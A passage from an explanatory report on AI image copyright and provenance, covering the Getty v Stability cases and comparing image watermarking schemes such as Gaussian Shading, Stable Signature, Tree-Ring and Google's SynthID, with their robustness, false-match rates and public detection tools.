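The model's size supports her conclusion about most of the pictures. Stability advertised that the first version would run in less than 10 gigabytes of graphics memory, and the parts of the dataset used to train the various versions list about 3 billion pictures. That leaves a few bytes for each picture, whereas a small compressed photograph takes tens of thousands. But Carlini and colleagues got diffusion models to reproduce individual training pictures, so the weights must contain enough information to rebuild those few. Getty did not base its claim on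 such pictures, and a photographer whose work a model had memorised would have a stronger argument.

Getty's reading also has a practical advantage, because without it a company can train a model in a country that allows the copying and then sell it in one that doesn't. However, the same reading might cover a textbook on composition whose author illegally photocopied a thousand photographs while writing it. The photocopying would infringe copyright, but few people would call the textbook an infringing copy if it contained none of the photographs. Getty could answer that training uses the photographs much more directly than the author does. That is a good reason to regulate training, but it doesn't make the trained model a copy.

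The judge gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025. She said the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" (Tobitt, 2025). She refused Stability permission to appeal on trade marks, so it would have to ask the Court of Appeal directly, according to *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim*. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* indicates that Getty's appeal was due to be heard in November 2026.

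Getty might not gain much by winning. Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that the weights enter the UK only when somebody downloads the model. When people use it through a website, the weights stay on foreign servers, so Stability could probably avoid liability by offering only the online version.

### The American case

Getty dropped its claim about training in London, but the question is still open in California, where Getty accuses Stability of copying more than 12 million photographs for training. Stability asked the federal court to dismiss six of the seven claims. Eslinger (2026) reports in *Stability AI Says Garbled Pics Don't Support Getty Claims* that Stability argued garbled pictures could not support claims about trade marks or false copyright information.

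On 23 April 2026 Judge Trina Thompson dismissed only one of Getty's claims. The claims for copyright infringement, trade mark infringement, trade mark dilution and unfair competition go ahead, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getty’s AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability’s Bid for Dismissal* (2026). At this stage a judge decides only whether the allegations would support the claims if they were true, so Getty still has to prove them.

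Getty brought the dismissed claim under section 1202, the law on copyright management information discussed in connection with Li's picture. A Getty banner on a picture that Getty never took is false information about its source, but the law also requires intent to assist or hide infringement. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Getty Images mostly wins surviving motion to dismiss claims* (2026) quotes the judge's reasoning: Getty seemed to concede in its own complaint that the marks were accidental by-products of training. Accidental marks are poor evidence of intent, even though they are good evidence that the model was trained on Getty's pictures. The judge allowed Getty to amend the claim.

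### What a reproduced mark proves

A recognisable Getty banner in a generated picture is strong evidence that the model trained on pictures with that banner, because a model is very unlikely to produce a particular company's name and logo by chance. In the London case, Stability's own expert accepted the connection.

The watermark is weaker evidence of where the developer got the pictures. A Stability employee, discussing a watermarked picture from an early SD XL model, suggested that the mark came from Getty images that people had copied to Pinterest. If so, the developer would have trained on Getty's photographs without taking them from Getty's website.

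The mark also cannot show which photograph a generated picture copies, because the model learns the mark from many pictures and can add it to a scene that none of them shows. The banner over the two hugging girls in one user's picture, for example, does not mean that Getty has a photograph of those girls. To show that a generated picture copies a particular photograph, somebody has to compare the two. The mark does not help individual photographers much either. Unlike the agency's name, the photographer's name below it changes from preview to preview, so the model has far less opportunity to learn it.

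A lack of marks in a model's output proves even less. Stability admitted that it had trained every version of SD XL and version 1.6 on at least one of Getty's sample photographs, yet these models almost never produced a mark. A filter that removes marked previews will miss a clean copy of a Getty photograph on a newspaper's website. Developers who filter carefully can therefore train on an agency's photographs without leaving a visible sign.

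The public dataset was better evidence than the marks, because anyone could search it for a particular photograph's web address. Such a search is possible only if developers disclose their training data, and the documentation for SD XL no longer described it. An invisible mark might survive in the clean copies as well as the previews, but it would help only if the model learned to reproduce it.

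## Watermarks that identify the account: Gaussian Shading

The Getty marks in Stable Diffusion's pictures were accidental traces of the photographs it was trained on. A company that runs an image generator can also mark its pictures deliberately, with a different mark for each customer. Gaussian Shading (2024) does this by hiding each account's payload in the random noise that a diffusion model starts from.

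### A shared mark or one for each account

Yang, Zeng and colleagues designed Gaussian Shading for the parties introduced earlier. Alice runs the generator as an online service, Bob and Trudy are her customers, and Carol takes images that other people generated.

Suppose Carol finds a picture of a castle that Bob generated and sells prints of it as her own drawing. Alice can show that the picture came from her service because she puts the same mark in everything the service produces. Carol has never had an account, so Alice doesn't have one to look for.

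Trudy makes a fake photograph of a politician's arrest, then compresses and brightens it to avoid being traced. The shared mark would again show that the picture came from Alice's service, but Bob's pictures contain it too. To find Trudy, Alice needs to give each account a different payload and compare the one in the picture with every entry in her register. A match also shows that the picture came from her service, but every entry adds a chance of a false match.

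### From payload to picture and back

To make a 512 × 512 pixel image, Stable Diffusion starts from 16,384 random numbers arranged in a 4 × 64 × 64 latent grid. The numbers follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, centred on zero. Gaussian Shading sets whether each number is positive or negative and picks its size at random.

Alice gives Trudy's account a payload of 256 bits and repeats it 64 times, which fills the grid exactly. The repetition would leave a pattern in the noise, so she encrypts the result with the stream cipher ChaCha20, which makes the bits look like coin flips to anyone without the key. The cipher expands a secret key into a long string of random-looking bits, the keystream, and flips a payload bit wherever the keystream has a 1.

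Each encrypted bit $c$ then selects half of the bell curve, the negative half for 0 and the positive half for 1. The software draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and sets

$$z = \Phi^{-1}\left(\frac{u+c}{2}\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a cumulative probability into a position on the bell curve. If $u$ is 0.5, a 1 gives 0.674 and a 0 gives −0.674. Half of the encrypted bits are 1s on average, so the two halves of the curve fill up equally and the numbers have the same distribution as ordinary starting noise. The model then generates the picture as usual, without any extra training.

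When the fake photograph turns up, Alice compresses it back into a latent grid and runs the generation process approximately backwards to estimate the starting noise. She doesn't need to know the prompt, and the researchers used an empty one for this step. She then decrypts the signs of the numbers in the noise with the same keystream, which gives her 64 copies of each payload bit, and takes the majority value for each bit.

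The vote can correct a great deal of damage. Suppose that Trudy's editing flips 30% of the signs at random. A payload bit comes out wrong if more than half of its copies are wrong, or half the time if there is a tie:

$$\sum_{i=33}^{64}\binom{64}{i}0.3^i\,0.7^{64-i}+\frac{1}{2}\binom{64}{32}0.3^{32}\,0.7^{32}\approx 0.0004$$

That is about one bit in 2,300. If editing flips 40% of the signs, about 5% of the payload bits are wrong. Yang, Zeng and colleagues deliberately flipped signs and regenerated the pictures, and could still read the payload reliably when fewer than 40% of the signs were flipped. At higher rates, the picture changed so much that they considered it a different one.

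A longer payload leaves fewer copies of each bit for the vote that recovers it, so accuracy falls. Across nine kinds of damage, including heavy compression, cropping, blurring and strong brightening, average bit accuracy was 99.6% with 64 bits, 97.2% with 256, 87.7% with 1,024 and 73.0% with 4,096, where each bit has only four copies.

The researchers also simulated a service with a million accounts, of which 1,000 had generated ten pictures each. They traced pictures to the right account almost perfectly after seven of the nine kinds of damage, and 95.5% of the time after brightening, the hardest kind.

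The method works only with samplers that Alice can run backwards, and only while she controls the starting noise. A customer with a copy of the model could start from unmarked noise.

### Marks in the decoder and in the noise's frequencies

Stable Signature is better suited to a company that gives customers their own copies of a model. Fernandez and colleagues put the payload in the decoder, so a customer can't avoid it by changing the starting noise. However, each account needs its own decoder, which takes about a minute to fine-tune, so a million accounts would take one graphics processor nearly two years. Customers can also weaken the watermark by combining their models. When the researchers averaged the weights of two customers' decoders, the bits that the payloads had in common survived and the others became random. A picture from the combined model would match each payload in about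 36 of 48 places, too few to accuse either customer. In Yang, Zeng and colleagues' tests, Stable Signature's bit accuracy after damage averaged about 75%, against 97% for Gaussian Shading, although it did slightly better on cropped pictures. It failed completely on blurred ones. This may be partly due to the kinds of damage used in its training.

Tree-Ring also hides its mark in the starting noise, but puts it in the noise's frequencies. A Fourier transform describes a grid of numbers as a mixture of waves, with the broadest waves at the centre. *Tree-Ring Watermarks* (Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2023) replaces the values near the centre with concentric rings, each with a constant value. Rotating a picture rotates its frequencies by the same angle, which leaves the rings unchanged. To check a picture, the provider estimates its starting noise and measures how far the central frequencies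 are from the expected rings. From this distance, the provider calculates the probability that an unmarked picture would come as close by chance. Tree-Ring is good for detection but poor for tracing. *Hidden in the Noise* (2024) notes that its detector has trouble telling one set of rings from another, so a provider could give distinct marks to only a small number of accounts.

### A million chances of a false match

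Adding accounts makes false matches more likely even if nothing else changes. In the earlier 48-bit example, an unmarked picture had about a 3.1 in 10 million chance of matching one particular payload in at least 41 places. If Alice compares it with a million payloads, the chance that it matches somebody's is

$$1-\left(1-3.12\times10^{-7}\right)^{1{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.27$$

More than a quarter of unmarked pictures would appear to come from one of her customers. A looser threshold fails with far fewer accounts. Lei, Gai and colleagues (2024) suggest that 34 matching bits out of 48 are enough to confirm a watermark in *DiffuseTrace*, another scheme that gives each user a mark in the starting noise. This is reasonable for checking one payload, since an unmarked picture passes about 0.3% of the time. If Alice used this threshold to search a register of 1,000 accounts, about 94% of unmarked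 pictures would match at least one account.

Alice can keep the overall chance below one in a million by requiring more matching bits. The table gives the number she needs if the bits from unmarked pictures behave like coin flips.

| Accounts | Matches needed out of 48 | Matches needed out of 256 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 167 |
| 1,000 | 44 | 176 |
| 1,000,000 | 47 | 184 |

With 48 bits and a million accounts, a marked picture can lose only one bit, so Alice would miss many edited pictures. Using 256 bits raises that limit to 72. A picture that keeps 97% of its bits then has about 249 matches, well above the 184 required.

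The experiments show the same drawback. With 48 bits and 100,000 accounts, Fernandez and colleagues identified the right account for 98% of unedited pictures, but only 40% of pictures that had been cropped, brightened and compressed. They add that a customer who makes three pictures would be caught about 80% of the time. This assumes the three failures are independent, which is optimistic if the customer makes similar pictures and edits them all the same way.

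Longer payloads also help avoid blaming the wrong customer for a marked picture. If Alice gives a million accounts random 48-bit payloads, there is nearly a 90% chance that at least one pair of payloads will differ by no more than two bits. A few reading errors could then make those two accounts impossible to tell apart. With 256-bit payloads, even the closest pair would probably differ by about 73 bits.

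A rate of one in a million may still be too high, because a site that checked a billion unmarked pictures a day would get about a thousand false matches. Alice could require 203 of the 256 bits to match, and the site would then expect less than one false match in a thousand years. That figure should not be taken literally, because Yang, Zeng and colleagues checked their formula on 50,000 unmarked photographs, far too few to measure such a tiny rate. But their encryption makes the coin-flip assumption more plausible than it is for Stable Signature, whose raw bits were lopsided.

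### What "performance-lossless" means

Yang, Zeng and colleagues call their watermark performance-lossless because, under certain assumptions, nobody without the key can tell marked pictures from ordinary ones. Let $A$ be any test that runs in a feasible amount of time and outputs 1 when it judges a picture to be marked. For a marked picture $X^s$ and an ordinary picture $X$, the definition requires

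$$\left|\Pr[A(X^s)=1]-\Pr[A(X)=1]\right|<\mathrm{negl}(\rho)$$

where $\rho$ is the length of the key and the right-hand side becomes negligible as the key gets longer. If marked pictures were blurrier or less varied, a test could pick up the difference, so the definition covers quality as well as secrecy.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose someone has a test that can spot marked pictures. They could take a string of bits that came from either ChaCha20 or real coin flips, use it to choose the signs of the starting noise, generate a picture and run the test. The result would help reveal where the bits came from. Cryptographers believe no feasible method can distinguish ChaCha20's output from random bits, so there should be no such test for pictures either. The same reasoning suggests that a model trained on the pictures probably could not learn the mark.

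The proof assumes that ChaCha20 is secure, that Alice keeps her key secret and that the rest of the generation process is unchanged. It also covers only one picture. Thietke, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Towards A Correct Usage of Cryptography in Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models*, point out that this is unrealistic, since customers make many pictures. If Alice uses the same keystream and payload each time, all of an account's starting grids have the same signs. Any two of them then have a correlation of $2/\pi$, or about 0.64, whereas independent noise would have none. Somebody who estimates the noise behind two pictures can easily notice this.

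The customer may also notice a reused keystream, because it makes the pictures more alike. Thietke and colleagues measured variety with LPIPS, which uses a neural network to score how different two pictures are. Ordinary pictures scored 0.630 and pictures with a reused keystream scored 0.547.

They solve this by giving the cipher a new nonce (a number that Alice uses only once) for each picture. Combining the nonce with the key produces a different keystream each time. The variety score then rose to 0.627, almost the same as without a watermark. They also proved that marked pictures are indistinguishable from ordinary ones, even to somebody who has seen many marked pictures, provided Alice never repeats a nonce.

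### Finding the right key

Changing the nonce makes the payload harder to decrypt, because Alice has to know which nonce she used. She can't attach it to the picture as plain data, because repeating it often enough to survive editing would create a detectable pattern. Thietke and colleagues conclude that she must store every nonce and try all of them on each suspicious picture.

Storing the nonces is a small problem, since a billion of them at 12 bytes each would fit in 12 gigabytes. Searching them is a much bigger problem. Each attempt needs 16,384 bits of keystream, so checking one picture against a billion nonces would mean generating about two terabytes. The extra attempts also create more chances of a false match, but if Alice records which account used each nonce, requiring at least 191 of the 256 bits to match would keep the overall chance below one in a million.

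In 2025 two successors avoided the search by hiding the changing part of the key in the picture. *Gaussian Shading++* uses half of the latent grid for a random 32-bit seed. It encodes the seed with a pseudorandom error-correcting code, so the encoded bits look random but Alice can repair errors in them. She recovers the seed, then combines it with a fixed secret key to decrypt the 256-bit payload in the other half of the grid.

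Each payload bit now has 32 copies instead of 64. To compensate, the new reader gives more weight to numbers far from zero, whose signs are more reliable. With a million accounts, it traced over 96% of pictures correctly after most kinds of damage, and 92% after random noise. The original method was more robust in the same tests, but it used a fixed keystream. The new method's weak point is the seed, because if Alice misreads it, she can't decrypt anything else.

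The other successor is *T2SMark*, by a different Yang (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2025). Because a number near zero easily changes sign and one far from zero seldom does, *T2SMark* puts payload bits only in numbers beyond ±0.674, which make up half of the bell curve. It fills the other positions with random numbers closer to zero. One quarter of the grid carries a random 16-bit session key, which Alice reads with a fixed master key. The session key then unlocks the payload in the remaining three quarters. Each payload bit has only 24 copies, but each copy is more reliable.

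The researchers compared their method with earlier ones on Stable Diffusion 2.1. They used a fixed key and payload for each method, and trained a neural network on 16,000 pictures to tell marked from unmarked ones. In the last column, 50% is what guessing would score.

| Method | Bit accuracy after damage | Variety (LPIPS) | Marked and unmarked pictures told apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | – | 0.707 | – |
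| Stable Signature | 74.6% | 0.692 | not tested |
| Tree-Ring | – | 0.694 | 97.1% |
| Gaussian Shading, fixed keystream | 95.5% | 0.645 | 99.4% |
| PRC watermark | 50.2% | 0.707 | 53.2% |
| T2SMark | 97.5% | 0.707 | 57.8% |

The PRC watermark, by Gunn, Zhao and Song, uses a pseudorandom error-correcting code for the whole payload. It did unusually badly here. In the *Gaussian Shading++* tests, which used milder damage and estimated the noise more exactly, it kept at least 93% of its bits. The result for Gaussian Shading applies when the provider reuses a keystream, so it does not contradict the proof for single pictures.

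T2SMark scores well on variety but loses some secrecy, since 57.8% is clearly above chance. Yang, Fang and colleagues acknowledge that concentrating the session key in large numbers leaves a detectable trace. The session key is also only 16 bits long, which they consider enough because no customer is likely to use up all 65,536 values. But after about 300 pictures, there is already an even chance that two have the same session key. Such repeats hardly affect variety, since they involve only an occasional pair of pictures, but they rule out the kind of secrecy that Thietke and colleagues proved for fresh nonces. A 32-bit session key would make repeats much rarer but would lower bit accuracy on damaged pictures to 94.8%.

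### Letting outsiders check

In all these schemes, normally only Alice can read the payload, because it takes her key and her model. A newspaper that wants to know who made the fake photograph has to trust her answer, which is a problem if she has reasons to protect a customer or to deny that her service made the picture.

*Gaussian Shading++* offers a version that anybody can check. Alice publishes what others need to estimate the starting noise and read the payload. She also splits the payload into 32 bits that identify the customer and a 224-bit digital signature, which only she can produce but anyone can verify. The signature makes forging a mark harder, though not impossible.

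A signature is valid only if every bit is right, so using one removes the watermark's generous allowance for errors. With signatures, the share of pictures that the researchers could trace fell from 97% to 72% after JPEG compression, from 96% to 36% after a median filter, which smooths out fine detail, and from 98% to 16% after blurring. The share was still 99% for undamaged pictures.

A real service might do worse, because 224 bits is short for this type of signature. The signature consists of two numbers, commonly 256 bits each. Adding a 32-bit identifier would bring the total to 544 bits, leaving room for only about 15 copies of each bit in half of the grid.

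Public checking also means the mark is no longer secret, since anyone can find it with the published reader. Customers may lose some privacy too. The scheme includes a public register of their payloads, so a stranger could discover that the same account made two pictures Bob posted under different names. A provider could reduce this risk by letting only courts or selected fact-checkers read the marks, but everyone else would then have to trust those courts or fact-checkers instead of Alice.

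### From an account to a person

A correct match identifies only an account, and someone other than its holder may have used it. To connect the picture with Trudy, Alice would need other records, such as the time of the request, the prompt, the IP address and the payment details. If she keeps the prompts and pictures, she can search the account's history for the original of the fake photograph. Finding it there would be much stronger evidence than the payload alone.

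If Carol says that she drew the castle, Bob's payload in her file is good evidence that she didn't. Whether Bob owns the copyright is a separate legal question, as it was in *Li v. Liu*.

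## Watermarking at internet scale: Google's SynthID

Gaussian Shading works only for a provider who controls a generator's starting noise and can run the generator backwards. Google has many generators, replaces them often and wants to mark the output of all of them, so it chose a post-hoc watermark called SynthID, which a separate encoder adds to the finished picture. Google announced SynthID in August 2023. In October 2025 Gowal and colleagues, who built the image version at Google DeepMind, explained why they designed it this way and how they tested it.

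### One encoder for every generator

An in-generation watermark depends on the model that makes the image. If Google watermarked images from five models in five different ways, a website would have to run five detectors on each image, or one detector trained to recognise all five marks. A post-hoc encoder needs only the pixels, so Google can use the same one for every model and use the payload to record which model made the image. Engineers can also update the encoder or switch it off without changing the generators.

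The computation needed to check pictures also influenced the choice. Gowal and colleagues expect detectors to run far more often than encoders, because social networks, search engines and companies that collect training data may want to check most of the pictures they handle. SynthID's detector works directly on the picture, without the slow backwards run that Gaussian Shading and Tree-Ring need.

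The main drawback of a post-hoc encoder is that it has to alter the picture. It also can't start until the picture is finished, so the user waits slightly longer. Google aims to keep the delay below 10% of the generation time. But the encoder can't make a model's pictures more alike, whereas Gaussian Shading did when the provider reused a keystream.

Google trains the encoder $f$ and the detector $g$ together. For detection, training looks for the pair of networks that minimises

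$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ell\big(g(\tau(f(x))),+1\big)+\ell\big(g(\tau(x)),-1\big)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x,f(x))\le\epsilon$$

where $x$ is a picture, $\tau$ is a random edit such as cropping, and $\ell$ is a penalty for wrong answers. The first term penalises missing the mark in an edited picture, and the second penalises finding a mark in an unmarked one. The condition limits how different the marked picture may look from the original. A larger $\epsilon$ allows a sturdier mark that is easier to see.

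### Detection without the payload

Gaussian Shading and Stable Signature detect a mark by comparing its payload with known ones. SynthID's detector instead gives a separate score for whether any mark is present, whatever its payload. Many people who check a picture only want to know whether it is marked, so the software doesn't always have to read the payload.

The separate score is also more reliable after heavy editing. Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, a version that Google offers to other companies, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. After the most severe combinations of edits, the score caught 98.1% of marked pictures, while counting matching payload bits caught about 92%. On average, 89.5% of the 136 payload bits were correct after those edits, so about 14 were wrong. Without error correction, an account number that filled the payload would usually be unreadable, but the detector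 could still detect the mark.

### How the researchers tested invisibility

Automatic measures of picture quality can miss defects that people easily notice, especially small ones, so Gowal and colleagues relied mainly on people. During development, team members compared marked and unmarked versions of a picture side by side and tried to pick the marked one. The team aimed for a success rate between 40% and 60%. At 60%, they would spot the mark in a fifth of the pairs and guess at the rest, so the target allows some visible marks. But the test was hard to pass in other ways, because the team members could zoom in, knew what earlier marks looked like and deliberately chose difficult pictures. Marks are hardest to hide in black-and-white photographs, flat-coloured logos, pixel art and slow gradients.

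Outside raters saw one picture at a time, as ordinary users do, and looked for defects. For the published comparison, the researchers made 1,000 pictures in 25 categories with Google's Imagen model. For each of eight watermarks, they collected 5,000 ratings of marked pictures and 5,000 of unmarked ones. They added ten pictures with obvious defects and excluded raters who recognised fewer than 70% of them.

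SynthID-O caused the smallest increase in reported defects, followed by VideoSeal 1.0, Microsoft's InvisMark and Watermark Anything. StegaStamp, a system from 2020, caused the largest. TrustMark-Q, a version of TrustMark that favours image quality, scored well on the automatic measures but poorly with the raters.

Gowal and colleagues call a watermark invisible if such a study finds no statistically significant difference between marked and unmarked pictures. This is weaker than showing there is no difference. Suppose raters report defects in 20% of unmarked pictures. With 5,000 ratings each for marked and unmarked pictures, the margin of error for the difference is about 1.6 percentage points. A watermark that spoiled 1% of pictures could therefore easily pass, although it would spoil 1.8 billion pictures out of 180 billion.

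### Thirty edits and one threshold

Gowal and colleagues chose 30 "basic" edits that a large watermarking system should withstand. They looked for changes that anyone can make with a phone or a social media app and that leave the picture's meaning intact. The list includes crops, rotations, flips, compression, noise, colour filters, added text and logos, and several combinations. Human judges helped set the maximum strength of each edit. The researchers criticise earlier tests for leaving out simple edits. The tests of Gaussian Shading, for example, had no rotations or flips.

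They also object to setting a different detection threshold for each edit. Suppose blurred pictures score at least 5 if marked and at most 4 if not, while sharpened pictures score at least 8 if marked and at most 6 if not. With a threshold of 4.5 for blurred pictures and 7 for sharpened ones, a researcher could report perfect results. A website's operator doesn't know how a picture was edited, and so needs one threshold for all pictures. A threshold of 7 would miss many of the marked blurred pictures.

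The main comparison used 10,000 ImageNet photographs at 512 × 512 pixels. The researchers applied each edit at a random strength and again at its most severe. For each watermark, they set a single threshold that gave an average false positive rate of 0.1% across the severe edits. The table shows the share of marked pictures that each system detected, for five of the eight systems, using midpoints where tied scores left a small range.

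| Edits | SynthID-O | Watermark Anything | VideoSeal 1.0 | TrustMark-Q | StegaStamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, random strength | >99.9% | 90.6% | 88.8% | 78.8% | 72.5% |
| All, most severe | 99.7% | 83.4% | 76.8% | 68.8% | 66.7% |
| Severe noise | >99.9% | 100% | 97.8% | >99.9% | 100% |
| Severe spatial changes | >99.9% | 76.0% | 51.7% | 25.8% | 15.6% |
| Severe combinations | 98.1% | 56.0% | 31.2% | 21.5% | 27.5% |

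Most of SynthID-O's lead comes from spatial changes, such as rotations and flips, and from combinations of edits. Google trained SynthID on a wide range of edits and also chose the edits for the test. The older systems may have failed partly because their developers didn't train them on some of these edits, so the comparison doesn't show that SynthID's underlying design is better. The difference in results still matters to somebody choosing a watermark today.

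Testing a watermark only against the most severe edits can miss weaknesses, because those edits are not always the hardest to survive. Watermark Anything detected its watermark in 84.0% of pictures after the most severe colour changes, but in only 81.3% after colour changes of random strength.

The false positive rate is also an average, so one of the 30 edits could produce false alarms on 3% of unmarked pictures and the average would still be 0.1% if the other 29 produced none. Dao and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested many watermark keys separately. A large platform would also need a rate much lower than 0.1%. Gowal and colleagues don't use the coin-flip formula to estimate such low rates, but 10,000 photographs are too few to measure them directly.

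### Marked, unmarked or undecided

Gowal and colleagues recommend comparing each new picture's score with the scores of pictures whose status is already known. This gives two p-values. Let $s(x)$ be the detector's score for a picture $x$, and suppose that Google has $n$ unmarked and $n$ marked pictures for calibration. Then

$$p_0(x)=\frac{1+\text{number of unmarked pictures scoring at least } s(x)}{n+1}$$

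$$p_1(x)=\frac{1+\text{number of marked pictures scoring at most } s(x)}{n+1}$$

A small $p_0$ means that unmarked pictures rarely score so high, and a small $p_1$ means that marked pictures rarely score so low.

Suppose that Google has 9,999 marked and 9,999 unmarked pictures, and wants to mislabel at most 0.1% of unmarked pictures and at most 1% of marked ones. Only four of the unmarked pictures score at least as high as a new picture, so $p_0$ is 0.0005 and Google can rule out "unmarked" at the 0.1% level. If 3,000 of the marked pictures score no higher than the new one, $p_1$ is about 0.3, which is ordinary for a marked picture. The software can therefore report a watermark.

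Suppose somebody has compressed another picture so heavily that 29 unmarked pictures score at least as high and 399 marked ones score no higher. The p-values are 0.003 and 0.04, so Google can't rule out either answer within its limits and can abstain. A system without this option would have to accept more errors of one kind or the other.

The method assumes that new pictures resemble the calibration pictures, which was not true of the chest X-rays in Dao and colleagues' tests. If people start uploading a new kind of picture, Google can add examples to the calibration set, which is much quicker than retraining the detector. The method doesn't assume that bits behave like coin flips or that scores follow a particular curve.

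Very low error rates require very large calibration sets, because no p-value can be smaller than $1/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of unmarked pictures in the set. Google needs at least 999,999 of them to use a threshold of one in a million. Adding edited copies of the same pictures can make the detector's decisions more robust, but it doubles the guaranteed upper limit on the error rate. Gowal and colleagues never saw the error rate rise that much.

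The SynthID paper suggests a similar procedure for the payload. The software tests each payload in use against the bits it has read, and abstains if more than one fits. Long payloads make this harder because a test that covers more bits has to be more lenient, so more wrong payloads pass. Several plausible payloads are often a sign that somebody has altered the picture.

### Why a released encoder is hard to fix

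Google can quickly replace its detector, and the new one will work on pictures marked years ago, but a new encoder improves only the pictures it marks. If Google discovered a weakness in its first encoder's marks, billions of pictures with those marks would already be on other people's phones and websites.

Google also has to keep detecting old marks, so each new encoder adds a version for the detector to recognise. This takes more computing and raises the chance of a false alarm. If the detector tested for three versions, each with a false positive rate of 0.1%, the combined rate could reach 0.3%. Forgers can also exploit a weakness in an old version for as long as the detector accepts that version. Gowal and colleagues therefore prioritise threats that they have to address in the encoder.

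### From trusted testers to a public website

Google's published totals of watermarked content have grown quickly. Gowal and colleagues reported more than ten billion images and video frames in October 2025, and Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* reported over 20 billion pieces of content that November. The total was over 100 billion images and videos by May 2026, according to *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* (Tarre, 2026). Google reported more than 180 billion images and videos in October 2026, according to *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* (Constantin, 2026). The 2025 figures included video frames or other kinds of content, so the totals are not strictly comparable.

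In May 2025, *SynthID Detector* (Kohli, 2025) announced a website for checking files, at first open only to journalists, media professionals and researchers. In November, Google let everyone check images in its Gemini app. The website opened to the public on 7 October 2026, when *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) described it as a way to find content from Google and its partners. It recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao, and Apple is due to join soon. According to a guide from the EBU, an association of public broadcasters, OpenAI adds SynthID to material from ChatGPT, its API and its coding tool Codex.

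The combined website is more useful than the earlier checkers because Gemini recognises only SynthID marks from Google's tools, and OpenAI's website only those from OpenAI's (Simons, 2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*). The new site is free, but users have to sign in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account. It keeps a record of each upload for 24 hours, and its terms ban bulk checks by software (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*), so a picture agency can't use it to scan its whole archive.

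People still check very few images for watermarks. Google's total of watermarked images and videos rose by about 80 billion between May and October 2026, or well over 500 million a day, while its checks in Search, Gemini and Chrome handled a little over one million requests a day. Gowal and colleagues expected the reverse, but they mainly had in mind automatic checks by platforms, which Google's figure may not include.

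In August 2026 Google also let users turn off the visible mark on pictures, videos and music from its AI tools. The invisible SynthID mark and the Content Credentials stay in the file (Gizchina, *Google Finally Lets You Remove Gemini's Visible AI Watermark*, 2026). Josh Woodward, the Google vice-president responsible for Gemini, said the company was balancing creative control and safety (Сизов, *Google тепер дозволить користувачам видаляти видимі водяні знаки*, 2026).

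The option makes sense for a designer who wants to put a generated picture on a poster. But without the visible mark, which could alert unsuspecting viewers, people will check a picture only if they already suspect it. The change also weakens the kind of inference that the Beijing court drew from the missing mark on Liu's copy, since a Gemini picture may lack a visible mark because the user turned it off.

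### Adding metadata and image search

Gowal and colleagues expect companies to use watermarks alongside Content Credentials and image search, since one can work when another fails. Content Credentials can give more detail than a yes-or-no watermark check, and image search can find related copies even if both the metadata and the watermark are lost.

Google has added both SynthID and Content Credentials checks to its consumer products. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in May 2026 that Content Credentials checks would show whether a picture came from AI or a camera and whether anyone had edited it with generative AI (The National, 2026). 9to5Google's *Google is adding AI detection for photos, videos, and audio* explains that people can ask about a picture's origin in the search tools Lens and Circle to Search. A user can therefore look for other copies of a picture and check it for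 a SynthID mark in the same tool.

A provider can also search its own output. When it generates a picture, it computes a fingerprint, a short list of numbers that stays similar after ordinary edits, and stores it in a database. It can then compare a suspicious picture's fingerprint with the stored ones. This kind of search is more likely to produce false matches than to miss a copy, and false matches become more common as the database grows. If an unrelated picture has a one in a trillion chance of matching any particular fingerprint, it has about a one in six chance of matching at least one in a database of 180 billion. Deleting older fingerprints reduces the problem, but the provider can then no longer find the pictures they came from.

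Requiring both a watermark and a matching fingerprint would make forgery harder. A forger might put Google's watermark on a photograph of a politician, but Google would have no record of generating that photograph. However, the rule would also reject a picture that Google did generate if Google had since deleted the picture's fingerprint. The rule would therefore work best for recent pictures, or for providers willing to keep their records for years.

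### What a copyright claimant can conclude

A copyright claimant could learn much less from SynthID than from Gaussian Shading's account payload. The public website shows only whether an image has a mark, and Google's sample result reads "was made or edited with Google AI". It doesn't name the account or the owner. If Li's picture had carried a SynthID mark, Liu's copy would probably have carried it too. The mark would have confirmed that the picture was AI-generated, which Li had already disclosed, but it wouldn't have helped the court decide who made it.

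A positive result doesn't show that AI generated most of the picture. A photographer who uses Gemini to remove a lamp post from a harbour photograph will get back a file with a SynthID mark. Somebody who copies the photograph might point to the mark and argue that no human made the picture. The photographer would need the original camera file to show how little had changed. Rijo also reports that, according to the website's guidance, the detector can very rarely find a mark in a picture that never had one, so people should collect other evidence.

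A positive result could help an agency in one situation. If a pirate uses Gemini to erase the banner from a Getty preview, the clean copy should contain a SynthID mark. Getty knows its original was an ordinary photograph, so the mark would be evidence that somebody had edited the copy with AI. Getty would still have to show that the pirate made the edit and did so to remove the banner.

As with any watermark, a negative result doesn't show that a human made the picture. Even a participating company's generator may have made it before the company adopted SynthID. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) points out that some generated pictures never get a mark, because an invisible one is hard to add to flat-coloured logos and nearly uniform images. This particularly affects designers, since ownership disputes often involve logos.

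Suppose half of the disputed pictures are AI-generated and 40% of those come from participating companies. Even if the detector never makes a mistake, a negative result lowers the chance that a picture is AI-generated only from 50% to 37.5%. The website has no "undecided" result, so a borderline picture probably gets the same "not detected" message as one with no watermark. A signed camera record would be much better evidence of a photograph's origin.

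Agencies could in principle use the same technology to mark their own photographs, because a post-hoc encoder works on any picture. But if Google's partners marked human-made photographs this way, a positive result would no longer suggest that AI was involved. The detector would have to use the payload to tell an agency's photographs from generated pictures, which would make the result less reliable on badly damaged copies. Gowal and colleagues list copyright tracking among the problems that SynthID will not solve on its own.

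## Copying an image-processing network: the 2020 surrogate experiments

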